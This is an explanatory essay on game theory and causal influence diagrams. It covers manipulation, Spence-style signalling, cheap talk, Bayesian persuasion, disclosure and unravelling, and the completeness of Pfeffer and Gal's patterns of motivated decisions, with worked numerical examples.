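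That result assumes that the commitment is final. After an attack, the deterrer would lose 1,000 by retaliating and only 1 by doing nothing. If it could choose again at that point, it would do nothing, and an adversary that knew this would attack. The deterrer's threat would then be empty for the same reason as the adversary's. Deterrence works here only if the deterrer can bind itself in advance to retaliate, even though retaliating would be the worse choice after an attack.

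A warning does not by itself make the pattern manipulation. In another version by Vonk and colleagues, the deterrer is strong or weak with equal probability and chooses whether to send an explicit or a vague message. Both sides' payoffs depend on the deterrer's strength and on whether the adversary attacks, but the message affects them only through the adversary's decision. In the equilibrium they examine, a strong deterrer is explicit and a weak one is vague, and the adversary attacks only the weak one, whatever the message. The deterrer gets 1 whenever it sends an explicit message, but only because it is strong in those cases. If its allies forced it to be explicit every time, it would still get 1 when strong and −1 when weak, for an expected payoff of 0. It expects the same when it chooses freely, so the wording makes no difference. In other games a message can matter because the adversary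 learns something from it, but that is signalling rather than manipulation.

### The ordinary sense of "manipulation"

Few people would say that an employer who buys a useful tool for a worker is manipulating him. She acts openly, he correctly judges that the job has become easier, and he gains by doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives different kinds of examples, such as guilt trips, gaslighting and peer pressure. In one, Irving tries to change Tonya's mind about doing something by drawing her attention to an aspect of it that she fears and stoking the fear.

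It is hard to say what these examples have in common. Covertness is one candidate, but a guilt trip may be obvious to its target. Another is that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to judge reasons. The clearest case is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's imaginary Black, who can control what somebody does by interfering with his brain. But someone who gives in to a guilt trip is usually responding to a reason, even if it is a bad one. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) holds that philosophers still lack a broad theory of either the meaning of manipulation or its moral status. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post on AI alignment, offers the guess that no exact definition exists.

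Pfeffer and Gal's technical sense of manipulation is kept apart from the ordinary sense mainly because neither implies the other. Their manipulation relies on B's judgement working properly. The employer buys the tool because she expects the worker to notice it, compare his costs with his wage and choose what is best for him. If Black controlled the worker's brain, he would not need to change the worker's payoffs. In the diagram, he would replace the worker's decision rule with one of his own. Gaslighting need not change the victim's payoffs either, because it changes the victim's beliefs.

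The senses overlap when somebody threatens to withdraw affection unless he gets his way. He changes what the other person stands to lose, and many people would call that emotional blackmail. The technical sense also allows secrecy, since Bob has to see that the tree is sick but doesn't have to know that Alice poisoned it.

There is also a moral reason for the distinction. Calling somebody manipulative is usually a criticism, and the three paths give no grounds for one. They are the same for the tool and the fine, although the worker would have much more to complain about with the fine. To judge the employer, one would need to know whether she had any right to fine him and what he could otherwise have expected, and the diagram records neither. A diagram would also leave out the complaint that Irving clouded Tonya's judgement. Agents in these diagrams choose whatever maximises their expected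 utility, so a modeller would have to represent her fear as a change in her payoffs or beliefs.

Antos and Pfeffer do not always distinguish the senses of manipulation. In their example of the principal and the agent, they also find manipulation in the other direction, from the agent's first task to the principal's second offer. They explain that a bad agent pretends to be good to get a higher price, and they call this deceiving the principal. In their account of a similar game, an agent who hides her type "manipulates the principal's beliefs". The scheme has other patterns for this kind of influence, because changing someone's beliefs is different from changing their payoffs.

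Some game theorists use "manipulation" to mean deliberate influence over beliefs. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player judges each move by its worst possible outcome. The opponent changes none of the payoffs but reveals information that rules out some of those outcomes. The player then switches to the other move, and the opponent gets 3 instead of 2.

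## Signalling what one knows

An employer may prefer applicants with a certificate even if she knows the course taught them nothing useful. If talented people find the course easier than others do, the certificate is evidence of talent. An applicant who takes the course to give the employer this evidence is signalling.

Let A make decision D, let B make decision E, and let C be some fact that B does not observe. Antos and Pfeffer's procedure for finding the pattern amounts to checking five conditions:

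- A's action depends on C, either directly or through something else that A observes;
- B can observe the action, or something it affects, before choosing;
- C matters to B's payoff, and what B already knows does not settle how;
- C matters to A's payoff by some route other than A's own action;
- B's choice affects A's payoff.

In the example, C is the applicant's talent. The conditions that A's action depends on C and that C matters to B together give the path Certificate ← Talent → Employer's payoff. This is a back-door path, meaning that its first arrow points into the action. Talent is a fork on the path, like the frost that burst the pipe and killed the geraniums. The certificate is therefore evidence about what the employer would gain by hiring, although it doesn't affect that gain. The path has to stay open given everything the employer knows apart from what the applicant's action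 affects. If the employer could observe talent, the path would be blocked and she would learn nothing new from the certificate.

C has to affect A's utility because A is assumed to play a well-distinguishing strategy. If it did not, A's action could not depend on C, and B could infer nothing about C from the action.

Antos and Pfeffer's printed procedure starts the back-door path at an ancestor of the action, such as Talent, rather than at the action itself. This is probably a slip, because no arrows lead into Talent. No back-door path can therefore start there, and the procedure would miss the simplest cases of signalling.

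### A certificate that teaches nothing

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence published the best-known model of signalling, which is about education and hiring. In the simplified version here, half of all workers are talented. Earning a certificate lowers a talented worker's utility by 1 and any other worker's by 4, perhaps because the others have to study for longer. Getting a job raises any worker's utility by 3. The employer gains 2 by hiring a talented worker and loses 3 by hiring any other worker.

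| | Employer hires | Employer does not hire |
|---|---|---|
| **Talented, with certificate** | worker 2, employer 2 | worker −1, employer 0 |
| **Talented, without** | worker 3, employer 2 | worker 0, employer 0 |
| **Not talented, with certificate** | worker −1, employer −3 | worker −4, employer 0 |
| **Not talented, without** | worker 3, employer −3 | worker 0, employer 0 |

Let μ be the probability, in the employer's view, that an applicant is talented. By hiring him she expects

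2μ − 3(1 − μ) = 5μ − 3,

so she is willing to hire only if μ is at least 0.6. If she knows nothing about an applicant, μ is 0.5 and she expects to lose 0.5. Without certificates, then, she hires nobody, and talented workers miss out on jobs that both sides would like them to have.

Now suppose that talented workers get the certificate, untalented workers don't, and the employer hires exactly those who have it. A talented worker gets 3 − 1 = 2, and would get nothing without the certificate. An untalented worker gets nothing, and would get 3 − 4 = −1 with the certificate. The employer can now infer from the certificate whether an applicant is talented. She gains 2 by hiring an applicant who has one, and would lose 3 by hiring an applicant who doesn't. Nobody can do better by changing strategy. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because the employer can tell the two types of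 worker apart by what they do.

All five conditions are needed for this to work. If workers didn't know how talented they were, those with certificates would be no better on average than the rest, and the employer would turn everyone down. She would also turn everyone down if she had to choose before seeing any certificates. If she could test for talent herself, she would hire talented workers anyway, and they could save the fee. If the certificate cost everybody 1, talent would make no difference to a worker's payoff, and every worker would be willing to buy a certificate that led to a job, so having one would be no evidence of talent. A worker with an equally good offer elsewhere would have no reason to pay to influence this employer.

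The workers separate because the certificate costs some of them more than others. For full separation, it must cost talented workers no more than the job is worth and cost the others at least that much. In Hammond and colleagues' version of the model, a job is worth 5, and university costs a hard-working person 1 and a lazy one 2. A lazy worker who gets the job by going to university still gains 3, so the two types cannot separate fully.

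Partial separation is possible in some such cases. Suppose the certificate costs untalented workers 2 instead of 4. In one equilibrium, every talented worker gets it, and so do two thirds of the others. The probability that an applicant with a certificate is talented is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 0.6,

which leaves the employer indifferent. She hires such applicants two times in three. An untalented worker therefore expects 3 × 2/3 = 2 from the certificate, exactly what it costs him, and is indifferent too. The certificate still carries some information, but it raises the probability of talent only from 0.5 to 0.6.

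Hammond and colleagues' payoffs also allow a pooling equilibrium, in which all types of worker do the same thing, so their actions reveal nothing about them. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. If half of the workers are of each type, it is willing to hire a worker without knowing their type. But in this equilibrium it would take the lack of a degree as a sign of laziness, so it hires only graduates, and every worker goes to university to avoid seeming lazy.

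### An equilibrium without certificates

The certificate example also has a pooling equilibrium, in which nobody gets a certificate and the employer hires nobody. She therefore never has to act on her opinion of applicants who have one. If she would give such an applicant a 0.5 probability of being talented, she would turn him down, because 0.5 is below her hiring threshold of 0.6. A talented worker who got the certificate would lose 1 and still not be hired, so he doesn't get it.

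The diagram is the same as in the separating equilibrium, so the pattern of signalling is still present. But in this equilibrium the certificate would only cost a worker money, which is a direct effect. Antos and Pfeffer acknowledge that the pattern can hold in the graph even though, with some numerical values, the first agent chooses the same action whatever he knows, in which case the second agent should ignore the action. In the certificate example, the numbers don't determine whether this happens, because the same payoffs allow both an equilibrium in which the certificate is decisive and one in which it is useless.

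The two refinements that removed empty threats do not help here. Subgame perfection excludes nothing because the employer's best response to a certificate depends on which workers get one. It failed for the same reason when the worker relied on a faulty report. Trembling-hand perfection does not help if talented and untalented workers are equally likely to get a certificate by accident, because the certificate is then no evidence of talent.

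In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test, the intuitive criterion, that does exclude the pooling equilibrium. Applying it means checking, for each action that nobody takes in the equilibrium, which types could possibly gain by taking that action.

1. For each type, find the most it could get from the unused action if the other agent responded in the most favourable way that some belief would justify. If this is less than the type gets in the equilibrium, rule that type out.
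2. Suppose the other agent believes that only the remaining types would take the action, and responds as well as possible given that belief. If one of those types would then be sure to gain by taking the action, reject the equilibrium.

An untalented worker gets 0 in the pooling equilibrium. With the certificate, he would get −1 even if the employer hired him, so the test rules him out. A talented worker also gets 0, but he could get 2 with the certificate. The employer should therefore conclude that anybody with a certificate is talented, and hire him. Talented workers would then get certificates, so the pooling equilibrium fails the test. The separating equilibrium passes because every action is used in it.

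In this example, an argument simpler than the intuitive criterion would have been enough. An untalented worker would lose more by getting the certificate than he would gain from the job, so he would be wrong to get it in any equilibrium. The intuitive criterion can apply in more cases because it compares the unused action with what each type gets in the equilibrium being examined, which may be much more than the worst that type could get.

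The criterion does not always select separation. If 70% of workers were talented, the employer would expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 from a random applicant, and there would be an equilibrium in which she hires everybody and nobody gets a certificate. Every worker would get 3, and no certificate could improve on that, so the criterion does not rule this equilibrium out. The separating equilibrium also exists, but it is worse for every worker. The talented get 2 instead of 3, because they have to pay to distinguish themselves, and the others get nothing. Only the employer gains, with an average of 1.4 instead of 0.5.

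In Spence's original model, workers can choose any amount of education. One group produces 1 and the other 2, and competition makes employers pay each worker what they expect him to produce. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5. The two groups would separate if employers required any amount between 1 and 2 units for the higher wage. If they required 1.5 units, a productive worker would get 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. But if a worker had only 1.1 units, the intuitive criterion says employers should believe he is productive, because a less productive worker could get at most 2 − 1.1 = 0.9 with that much education and already gets 1 without any. A productive worker could therefore get 2 − 0.55 = 1.45 by choosing 1.1 units. The same reasoning rules out every requirement above 1 unit, which is the lowest that separates the groups.

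This argument works only if employers assume that someone with an unexpected certificate chose to earn it after considering what employers would infer. *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (2025) points out that signalling games in the tradition of Spence and of Cho and Kreps typically assume that signalling is rational. An employer who thinks that people often take courses by mistake or for fun has less reason to be impressed.

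### Messages that cost nothing

A worker could more easily just say that he is talented. But if saying so got talented workers hired, other workers would say it too, so the employer has no reason to believe it. Talk can be informative if the speaker and the listener want more similar things than the worker and the employer do. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how similar the two sides' interests have to be, in a model of what game theorists now call cheap talk, meaning messages that take no effort or expense to send and that the listener cannot check.

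Suppose an architect has surveyed an old house and knows how much the repairs should cost. The owner knows only that the amount is somewhere between £0 and £100,000, with every amount equally likely. The architect tells her something, and she then sets the budget. She wants the budget to match the amount needed, but he likes to do things properly and would prefer it to be £10,000 higher. In thousands of pounds, write m for the amount needed, y for the budget and b for the architect's bias, which is 10. The payoffs are

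−(y − m)² for the owner and −(y − m − b)² for the architect.

All five conditions for signalling hold. The hidden fact matters to the architect because it changes which budget he wants, whereas in the job market it mattered to the worker because it changed how hard his signal was to send. The architect's message has no direct effect on him, so signalling is his only reason to choose one message over another.

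The architect cannot credibly tell the owner exactly how much the repairs need. If she believed whatever figure he gave, he would add £10,000 to it. If she took £10,000 off to correct for this, he would add £20,000. But he can credibly give her a rough idea. In one equilibrium, he says that the repairs are minor if they need less than £30,000 and major otherwise. The owner sets the budget at the middle of the range, which is £15,000 for minor repairs and £65,000 for major ones.

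To see why the architect is truthful, suppose the repairs need exactly £30,000. He would like a budget of £40,000, and both budgets are £25,000 away from it, so he is indifferent. If the repairs need less, he prefers £15,000 to £65,000, because the higher budget would be too much even for him. If they need more, he prefers £65,000. For a general bias b, the dividing line k has to satisfy

k + b = ½ × [k/2 + (k + 100)/2],

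where the right-hand side is the point halfway between the two budgets. This gives k = 50 − 2b. If the bias is £25,000 or more, there is no room for a dividing line above zero, and the architect cannot tell the owner anything useful. She then sets the budget at £50,000 whatever he says.

With a smaller bias, he can make finer distinctions. Crawford and Sobel's result for this case is that an equilibrium with n different ranges exists if and only if

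2n(n − 1)b < 100.

A bias of £10,000 allows two ranges, £5,000 allows three and £1,000 allows seven. The architect can convey the exact amount only if he has no bias. Each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so the owner learns more when the repairs are cheap. A low estimate is easier to believe because the architect has a reason to exaggerate the cost.

Even two ranges reduce the owner's typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, from about £29,000 to about £18,000. The architect's average loss is always the owner's plus b², so he also does better on average when her budget is more accurate.

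There is still an equilibrium in which the architect talks at random and the owner ignores everything he says. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. The intuitive criterion cannot exclude it, because the criterion applies only to actions that nobody takes in the equilibrium, and an architect who talks at random may already be using every available message.

Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are at the far end of the scale. Antos and Pfeffer remark that selfish, rational agents in such a game have no reason to signal anything of interest to each other or to believe such a signal. This is right for cheap talk, but actions in these games can still be informative. In two-player poker, which is zero-sum, good players can learn something about an opponent's hand from a large bet, because players bet on strong hands more often than on middling ones.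 The player betting would prefer the opponent not to learn this, but could prevent it only by betting badly.

### Changing beliefs and changing payoffs

The certificate changes what the employer believes about a worker, while the tool in the earlier example changed what the worker would gain from effort. The tool's path to the worker's payoff follows the diagram's arrows all the way, but the certificate's back-door path starts by going against one.

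One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if somebody else chose the action. Suppose a charity pays for randomly chosen workers to take the course, no one else has a certificate, and the employer knows this. A certificate is now no evidence of talent, so she turns the holders down. Now suppose the course teaches a skill that adds 4 to the employer's gain from hiring anybody who has taken it. She gains 6 from a talented holder and 1 from any other, so she hires all of them, however the charity chose them. The first certificate gets workers hired only if talent influences who receives it, whereas the second raises the employer's payoff enough that she hires them whatever she believes about their talent.

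An action can both manipulate and signal. In Antos and Pfeffer's game with a principal and an agent, the price that manipulates the agent can also be a signal, because the principal knows whether the agent's current reputation is high, medium or low and the agent does not. The agent may see no point in trying to repair his reputation if he thinks it is low, and no need to try if he thinks it is high. A medium reputation is the most likely to change, so the principal wants an agent with a medium reputation to know that he has one.

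This example shows why the pattern does not determine what the agent should believe. The principal would also like an agent with a low reputation to think his reputation is medium, since he might then work harder. If she could use the same price to suggest this, an agent who understood her motives would learn little from the price.

Signalling can also be a reason against an action. In an open auction, a dealer who recognises a genuine antique chair may avoid bidding, because the other bidders would take her bid as evidence that the chair was genuine and bid more. In *The Structure of Signals*, Wellman, Hong and Page (2012) advise bidders to anticipate what their bids reveal. They use "signal" differently, to mean the private information an agent receives, so they would call the dealer's impression of the chair a signal and her bid an action based on it. They also show that bidders' values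 can be related even when one bidder's information would not help another judge what the item is worth to him. If the dealer wanted the chair only because it matched her curtains, her bid would give the others no reason to value it more.

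## Controlling what another agent can find out

An auctioneer who knows no more about a chair than the bidders do can still influence what they believe about it. Suppose he has to publish an expert's report and can ask for either a thorough or a cursory examination. The bidders know which he asked for. They learn nothing about the chair from his request, since he has no private knowledge of it, but the request determines how much they can learn from the report. Pfeffer and Gal call this pattern revealing-denying.

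Let A make decision D and let B make decision E. The pattern is present if the diagram has three paths:

- a directed path from D through some report R to E, so that B sees the report before choosing;
- a directed path from E to one of A's utility nodes, so that A cares what B does;
- a path D → R ← C → B's utility, where C is a fact that matters to B.

In the example, the last of these paths is Examination → Report ← Genuine → Bidder's payoff. Its first arrow points out of the action, whereas the first arrow of the back-door path in signalling points into the action. The report is a collider, so the path stays closed until B sees the report.

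Suppose half of all such chairs are genuine. A thorough examination finds a fault in every fake and in no genuine chair, while a cursory one never finds a fault. Before the report arrives, the chair is genuine with probability 0.5, whichever examination the auctioneer requested. If the report lists no fault, the probability rises to 1 after a thorough examination but stays at 0.5 after a cursory one. The choice of examination and the age of the chair are therefore dependent given the report, just as the blown bulb and the power cut became dependent once the lamp stayed dark.

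The path therefore has to be open given everything B observes when deciding. B must observe R or something downstream of it, because R is a collider and otherwise blocks the path. B must not observe C, because C is a fork on the same path and observing it would block the path. For example, a bidder who can already recognise a fake learns nothing from the report.

The procedure that Antos and Pfeffer print seems to use a different set, containing only B's observations that are not downstream of the action. This set would leave out the report, and the blocking rule in their proof would then close the path. This is probably another slip, because they say their algorithm finds revealing-denying in a game where a principal tests a worker's type over two rounds, and it could not do so with the printed set.

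A does not need to know C or care about it. In short definitions elsewhere, Antos and Pfeffer say that signalling concerns information of interest to both agents, while revealing-denying concerns information of interest to B.

As with the other patterns, the paths do not guarantee that an agent has a reason to control what another finds out. Suppose a genuine chair is worth £1,000 to the only bidder and a fake £100, and that she pays the chair's expected value to her. After a cursory examination she pays £550. After a thorough one she pays £1,000 half the time and £100 the other half, which also averages £550. An auctioneer who wants the highest average price therefore has no reason to prefer either examination. He would have a reason if the price she paid did not rise linearly with her confidence that the chair was genuine, for instance if she bought only when she was fairly sure.

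### A prosecutor who chooses the investigation

In 2011, the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow gave what is now the standard example of such a response. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the correct verdict, so she convicts if she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 or more. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor doesn't know the truth, but he chooses how to investigate. The judge knows which investigation he chose, and he has to report the result honestly.

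| Investigation | Probability of conviction | Probability of a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7 |
| One that settles the question | 0.3 | 1 |
| The best one for the prosecutor | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Without evidence, the judge stays at 0.3 and acquits. With conclusive evidence, she convicts the guilty and nobody else. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one three times in seven. The probability of an incriminating result is then

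0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6,

and the probability of guilt after such a result is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. If the result is not incriminating, the defendant is certainly innocent and goes free.

No investigation can lead the judge to convict more than 60% of defendants. She convicts only if the defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent, so at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, and only 30% of all defendants are guilty.

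The judge knows that half of the defendants she convicts are innocent, but when she sees an incriminating result she can do no better by acquitting. The investigation gives her information but makes her no more likely to be right than if there had been none. She would do better if she were bound in advance by a strict standard of proof. If she could convict only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9, the prosecutor's best investigation would produce convictions with probability 0.3/0.9, or one in three, and she would reach the correct verdict about 97% of the time. The standard helps her because it changes which evidence the prosecutor gathers. It has to be binding because a judge who was free to choose would convict when the probability of guilt was only 0.6.

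Now suppose that the initial probability of guilt is 0.7. With no evidence, the judge convicts everybody, so no investigation could raise the conviction rate, and a conclusive one would lower it to 0.7. The prosecutor therefore prefers not to investigate. Changing one probability has turned a reason to reveal into a reason to withhold without changing the arrows in the diagram, which is why the two reasons share a single pattern.

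Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method covers both cases. Write μ for the judge's probability of guilt after she sees the result, and v(μ) for the prosecutor's payoff, which is 0 if μ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. An investigation can spread μ out over several values, but their average has to equal the starting probability p. The best the prosecutor can achieve is therefore the height, at p, of the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upwards) lying on or above v. Here that height is

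2p if p is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

At 0.3 the curve's value is 0.6, while he gets 0 without evidence. At 0.7 its value is 1, which he already gets without evidence. For the auctioneer, v is a straight line that coincides with the curve everywhere, so no examination can help or harm him.

Kamenica and Gentzkow call their subject Bayesian persuasion. Economists also call it information design. In mechanism design, by contrast, the designer takes everyone's information as given and chooses the game they will play.

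The judge infers nothing about guilt from the prosecutor's choice of investigation, so the prosecutor is not signalling. If a clerk had picked the same investigation at random, the judge would have drawn the same conclusion from the result. By contrast, the certificates stopped being evidence of talent when the charity handed them out at random.

The prosecutor does depend on the judge knowing how he investigated. Suppose she sees only the result. If she convicted on incriminating results, he would choose an investigation that incriminates everybody, and only 30% of the people convicted would be guilty. She can work this out, so she acquits whatever the result, and he gets no convictions. All three paths remain, because his choice still affects what she sees. He would gain by committing to a fairer investigation that she could inspect, much as the employer gained by buying the tool where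 the worker could see it.

Control over information can also be a reason for suspicion. In a paper on Bayesian games, Antos and Pfeffer imagine an intelligence agency whose members collect information, summarise it and pass it to their superiors. Either none or two of the members are trying to subvert the agency. Antos and Pfeffer suggest that a loyal member should be more wary of colleagues whose positions allow manipulation, signalling or revealing-denying, and can also use these patterns to work out which items such a colleague might have falsified. The member can narrow the search this way without knowing anyone's exact payoffs. The patterns are not enough to identify a traitor, because positions of trust usually involve control over what other people find out.

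### Finding something out for oneself

When the two agents in the pattern are the same person at different times, revealing-denying is exploration. Suppose Leila is eating out tonight and again tomorrow. Her usual restaurant is worth 6 to her each evening. A new restaurant is excellent with probability 0.3 and mediocre otherwise. An evening there is worth 10 if it is excellent and 3 if it is mediocre, and one visit is enough to tell which it is.

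Tonight she expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 from the new restaurant, which is 0.9 less than from the usual one. If she had only one evening, she wouldn't go. But trying it tonight lets her go back tomorrow if it is excellent and return to her usual place if it isn't. She then expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 tomorrow instead of 6. The gain of 1.2 is more than the 0.9 she gives up tonight, so she tries the new restaurant.

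Eating the meal opens the path Tonight's choice → Tonight's meal ← Quality → Tomorrow's enjoyment. The loss of 0.9 is a direct effect, and the gain of 1.2 is the value of information about the new restaurant's quality.

The value of the information also depends on how long she can use it. If the new restaurant were excellent with probability 0.2, she would expect to lose 1.6 by trying it tonight and gain 0.8 on each later evening. She would need at least three later evenings for the gains to exceed the loss.

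Apart from the time or money she spends getting it, having more information tomorrow cannot leave Leila worse off, because she can ignore it and go where she would have gone without it. So someone whose aims stay the same has no reason to keep free information from herself. But the prosecutor may have a reason to keep it from the judge, who would use it to pursue her own aims.

People sometimes avoid information, often because they don't trust themselves with it. A student who currently wants to do well may decide not to add up her coursework marks, because she would stop revising if she found that she had already passed. A modeller can represent this by treating the student's later self as a separate agent with its own utility node. The student then has the same kind of reason to withhold evidence as the prosecutor who starts at 0.7.

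### A seller who can prove the quality

Neither the auctioneer nor the prosecutor knew the fact in question. When the agent knows the fact and can choose whether to prove it, revealing-denying and signalling occur together.

Under the definition in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), a statement proves that the actual situation is one of those in which the speaker could have made it. If only the owner of a sound car can obtain a certain certificate, showing it proves that the car is sound. Saying "this car is sound" proves nothing, because anybody can say it.

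Suppose a seller knows whether the quality of his goods is 1, 2 or 3. The buyer thinks the three are equally likely, and she pays a price equal to the quality she expects. The seller can prove the exact quality at no cost or stay silent, but he cannot forge a proof.

1. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would pay the average, which is 2. A seller with quality 3 could get 3 by proving it, so he does.
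2. Silence now means that the quality is 1 or 2, and the buyer pays 1.5 for silent sellers' goods. A seller with quality 2 therefore gains by proving it.
3. Only quality 1 is left, so the buyer pays 1 to anyone who stays silent. A seller with quality 1 gets 1 whether he proves it or not.

The buyer ends up knowing the quality in every case. The same argument works for any number of qualities, because if sellers of different qualities all stay silent, the one with the best product has something worth more than their average and would rather prove it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

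We can tell revealing from signalling by asking what would happen if somebody else made the choice. Suppose a regulator picks sellers at random, publishes the quality of their goods and forbids the other sellers to prove anything. Goods with a published quality of 3 still sell for 3, because the proof works whoever decided to release it, so that part of the effect is revealing. But the buyer now pays 2 for goods of unpublished quality, because silence no longer reflects a seller's choice. When sellers choose for themselves, she pays 1 for such goods. The difference is due to signalling, because she infers quality from an informed seller's decision to stay silent.

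The seller's ability to prove the quality also makes signalling possible here. He cares only about the price, so if he could make claims but not prove them, the quality would not affect his payoff from any given message, and his message could not depend on it. When he can prove the quality, it matters to him because it determines the price he gets by proving it.

If the seller had to choose, before learning the quality, between always proving it and never proving it, he would be in the auctioneer's position. The average price would be 2 under either policy, so he would be indifferent. Sellers of good quality have a reason to disclose only because they already know their quality is better than average.

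One of several reasons unravelling can stop early is that proof costs money. Suppose it costs 0.6. A seller with quality 3 still proves his quality, since the 2.4 he has left after paying is more than he could get by staying silent. If the buyer expects sellers with qualities 1 and 2 to stay silent, she pays 1.5 for a silent seller's goods. A seller with quality 2 would have only 1.4 left after paying for proof, so he stays silent, as she expected. In another equilibrium, she takes silence to mean quality 1, and he pays for proof because 1.4 is more than the 1 he would get by staying silent. If proof cost more than 1.5, no seller would buy it.

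The buyer may also be unsure whether the seller has any proof. Suppose half of all sellers have none, whatever their quality. Sellers with proof of quality 2 or 3 show it. Those with proof of quality 1 keep quiet, and the buyer can't tell them from sellers who have no proof. For each seller hiding quality 1 there is, on average, one without proof at each of the three qualities, so the buyer pays a silent seller (1 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.75. This is less than 2, so a seller who can prove quality 2 still does. The seller hiding quality 1 gets 0.75 more than he would if the buyer knew he had proof.

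The available proof may be too coarse. If the only certificate shows that quality is at least 2, sellers with quality 2 and 3 both show it and both get 2.5. A seller with quality 3 would like to prove more but cannot. These calculations also assume that the buyer notices when a seller is silent and considers why. If the buyer takes silence to mean average quality, sellers with quality 1 can say nothing and get 2 instead of 1.

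Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a different limit on proof. Whether a speaker's request is justified depends on two aspects of the situation. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rules that make the listener most likely to accept justified requests and reject unjustified ones.

What a buyer can infer from seeing one aspect of a product depends on who picked it. Suppose she wants a used car only if both the engine and the bodywork are good, and each is good with probability 1/2, independently of the other. If she chooses to check the engine and it is good, the probability that both are good is 1/2. If the seller chooses, he can show her something good in three of the four equally likely cases, and both are good in only one of those three. Seeing a good engine may then leave her with a probability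 of only 1/3, because she has to allow for his having chosen what to show her.

### Telling a cautious player one's plans

The prosecutor and the seller influence someone who calculates probabilities. The cautious player in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* considers only worst cases, and the opponent exploits this by truthfully announcing what it will do later. In the paper's simplest example, the cautious player moves left or right, and the opponent then chooses between two outcomes.

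| Cautious player's move | Worst payoff before the announcement | Worst payoff after it | What the player would actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Without an announcement, the cautious player goes right, which guarantees it at least 1, and gets 3. Suppose the opponent announces that it would respond to a move left by choosing the outcome that gives the cautious player 2. The worst payoff on the left rises from 0 to 2, so the cautious player goes left. Its guaranteed payoff rises from 1 to 2, but its actual payoff falls from 3 to 2, while the opponent gains.

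The opponent truthfully promises to do only what it would have done anyway. A player who expected the opponent to pursue its own interests could have predicted the outcome of both moves and would have gone right regardless of the announcement. The trick works because the cautious player makes no such predictions. It would still fail if the opponent's preferred outcome on the left were the one that gives the cautious player 0, because the worst payoff there would remain 0 after the announcement and the cautious player would still go right.

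The main theorem concerns longer games in which the two players alternate, each moving n times with two options at every move. If the opponent can bring about an outcome through truthful announcements, it needs at most n of them. With ten moves each, the game tree has 2²⁰ end points, more than a million, but ten announcements are enough. This small bound makes sense because the opponent has only n moves on the way to any one outcome, and the theorem covers only outcomes that the cautious player would go along with once it knew all n of those moves.

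This kind of influence resembles revealing-denying but does not fit Pfeffer and Gal's diagrams as they stand. The opponent reveals its own plan, whereas agents in an equilibrium already respond to one another's actual strategies. The diagrams also assume that every agent maximises expected utility. A cautious player assigns no probabilities that the announcement could change, and responds only because the announcement rules out some outcomes.

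## Whether these four reasons are all there are

Pfeffer and Gal's central theorem is that if every agent plays a well-distinguishing strategy, every motivated decision has at least one of the four patterns. Antos and Pfeffer later extended this claim to games whose players may hold different beliefs about the game. The partial converse is that wherever a pattern is present, some choice of numbers for the diagram makes the decision motivated.

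Completeness would mean little without the converse, because it is easy to write a complete list that is too crude to be useful. Once the other agents' strategies are fixed, an action can matter to an agent only if a path of arrows leads from the action to one of that agent's utility nodes. The single entry "my action might reach something I value" is therefore a complete list, and it needs no assumption about anybody's strategy. But it also covers actions that could matter only if another agent responded to them for no reason.

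### A hat that affects nothing

Suppose Nina chooses between a red hat and a blue one. The colour makes no difference to anybody's comfort or income, and she has no private information. Oscar sees the hat and decides whether to give her a prize that she values at 1. He neither gains nor loses by giving it. His rule is to give the prize only if the hat is red.

Nina expects a payoff of 1 from the red hat and 0 from the blue one, so her decision is motivated, but none of the patterns is present. The only path from the hat to her payoff runs through Oscar's decision, so there is no direct effect. The colour doesn't change what Oscar stands to gain, so she isn't manipulating him. She knows nothing he would like to know, so she has nothing to signal, and her choice doesn't affect how much he can learn about anything that matters to him.

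The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because Nina does best with the red hat and Oscar gets the same whatever he does. Subgame perfection excluded the worker's refusal to use the tool, because he would have lost 2 by carrying out his threat. It does not exclude this equilibrium, because Oscar loses nothing by keeping the prize from somebody in a blue hat. So the theorem is false without some restriction on strategies.

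One could add a fifth reason, that someone else responds to the action without having a stake in it. The theorem implies that every exception to the four patterns involves such a response.

### What counts as making a difference

Pfeffer and Gal describe well-distinguishing strategies as those in which all the distinctions an agent makes "really make a difference". One exact version of this condition uses Milch and Koller's test from *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (2008), which Antos and Pfeffer include in their procedure. An observation X is ignorable, or not requisite, at a decision D if D and the agent's other observations d-separate X from the agent's utility nodes downstream of D. Milch and Koller show that these are exactly the observations the agent can do without, whatever the numbers in the diagram and whatever strategies the agents play.

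The hat passes this test for Oscar. The only path from the hat to his payoff goes through his choice about the prize, and holding that choice fixed blocks the path. A well-distinguishing strategy cannot depend on an ignorable observation, so Oscar would have to give the prize with the same probability for either colour, and Nina would have no reason to prefer red.

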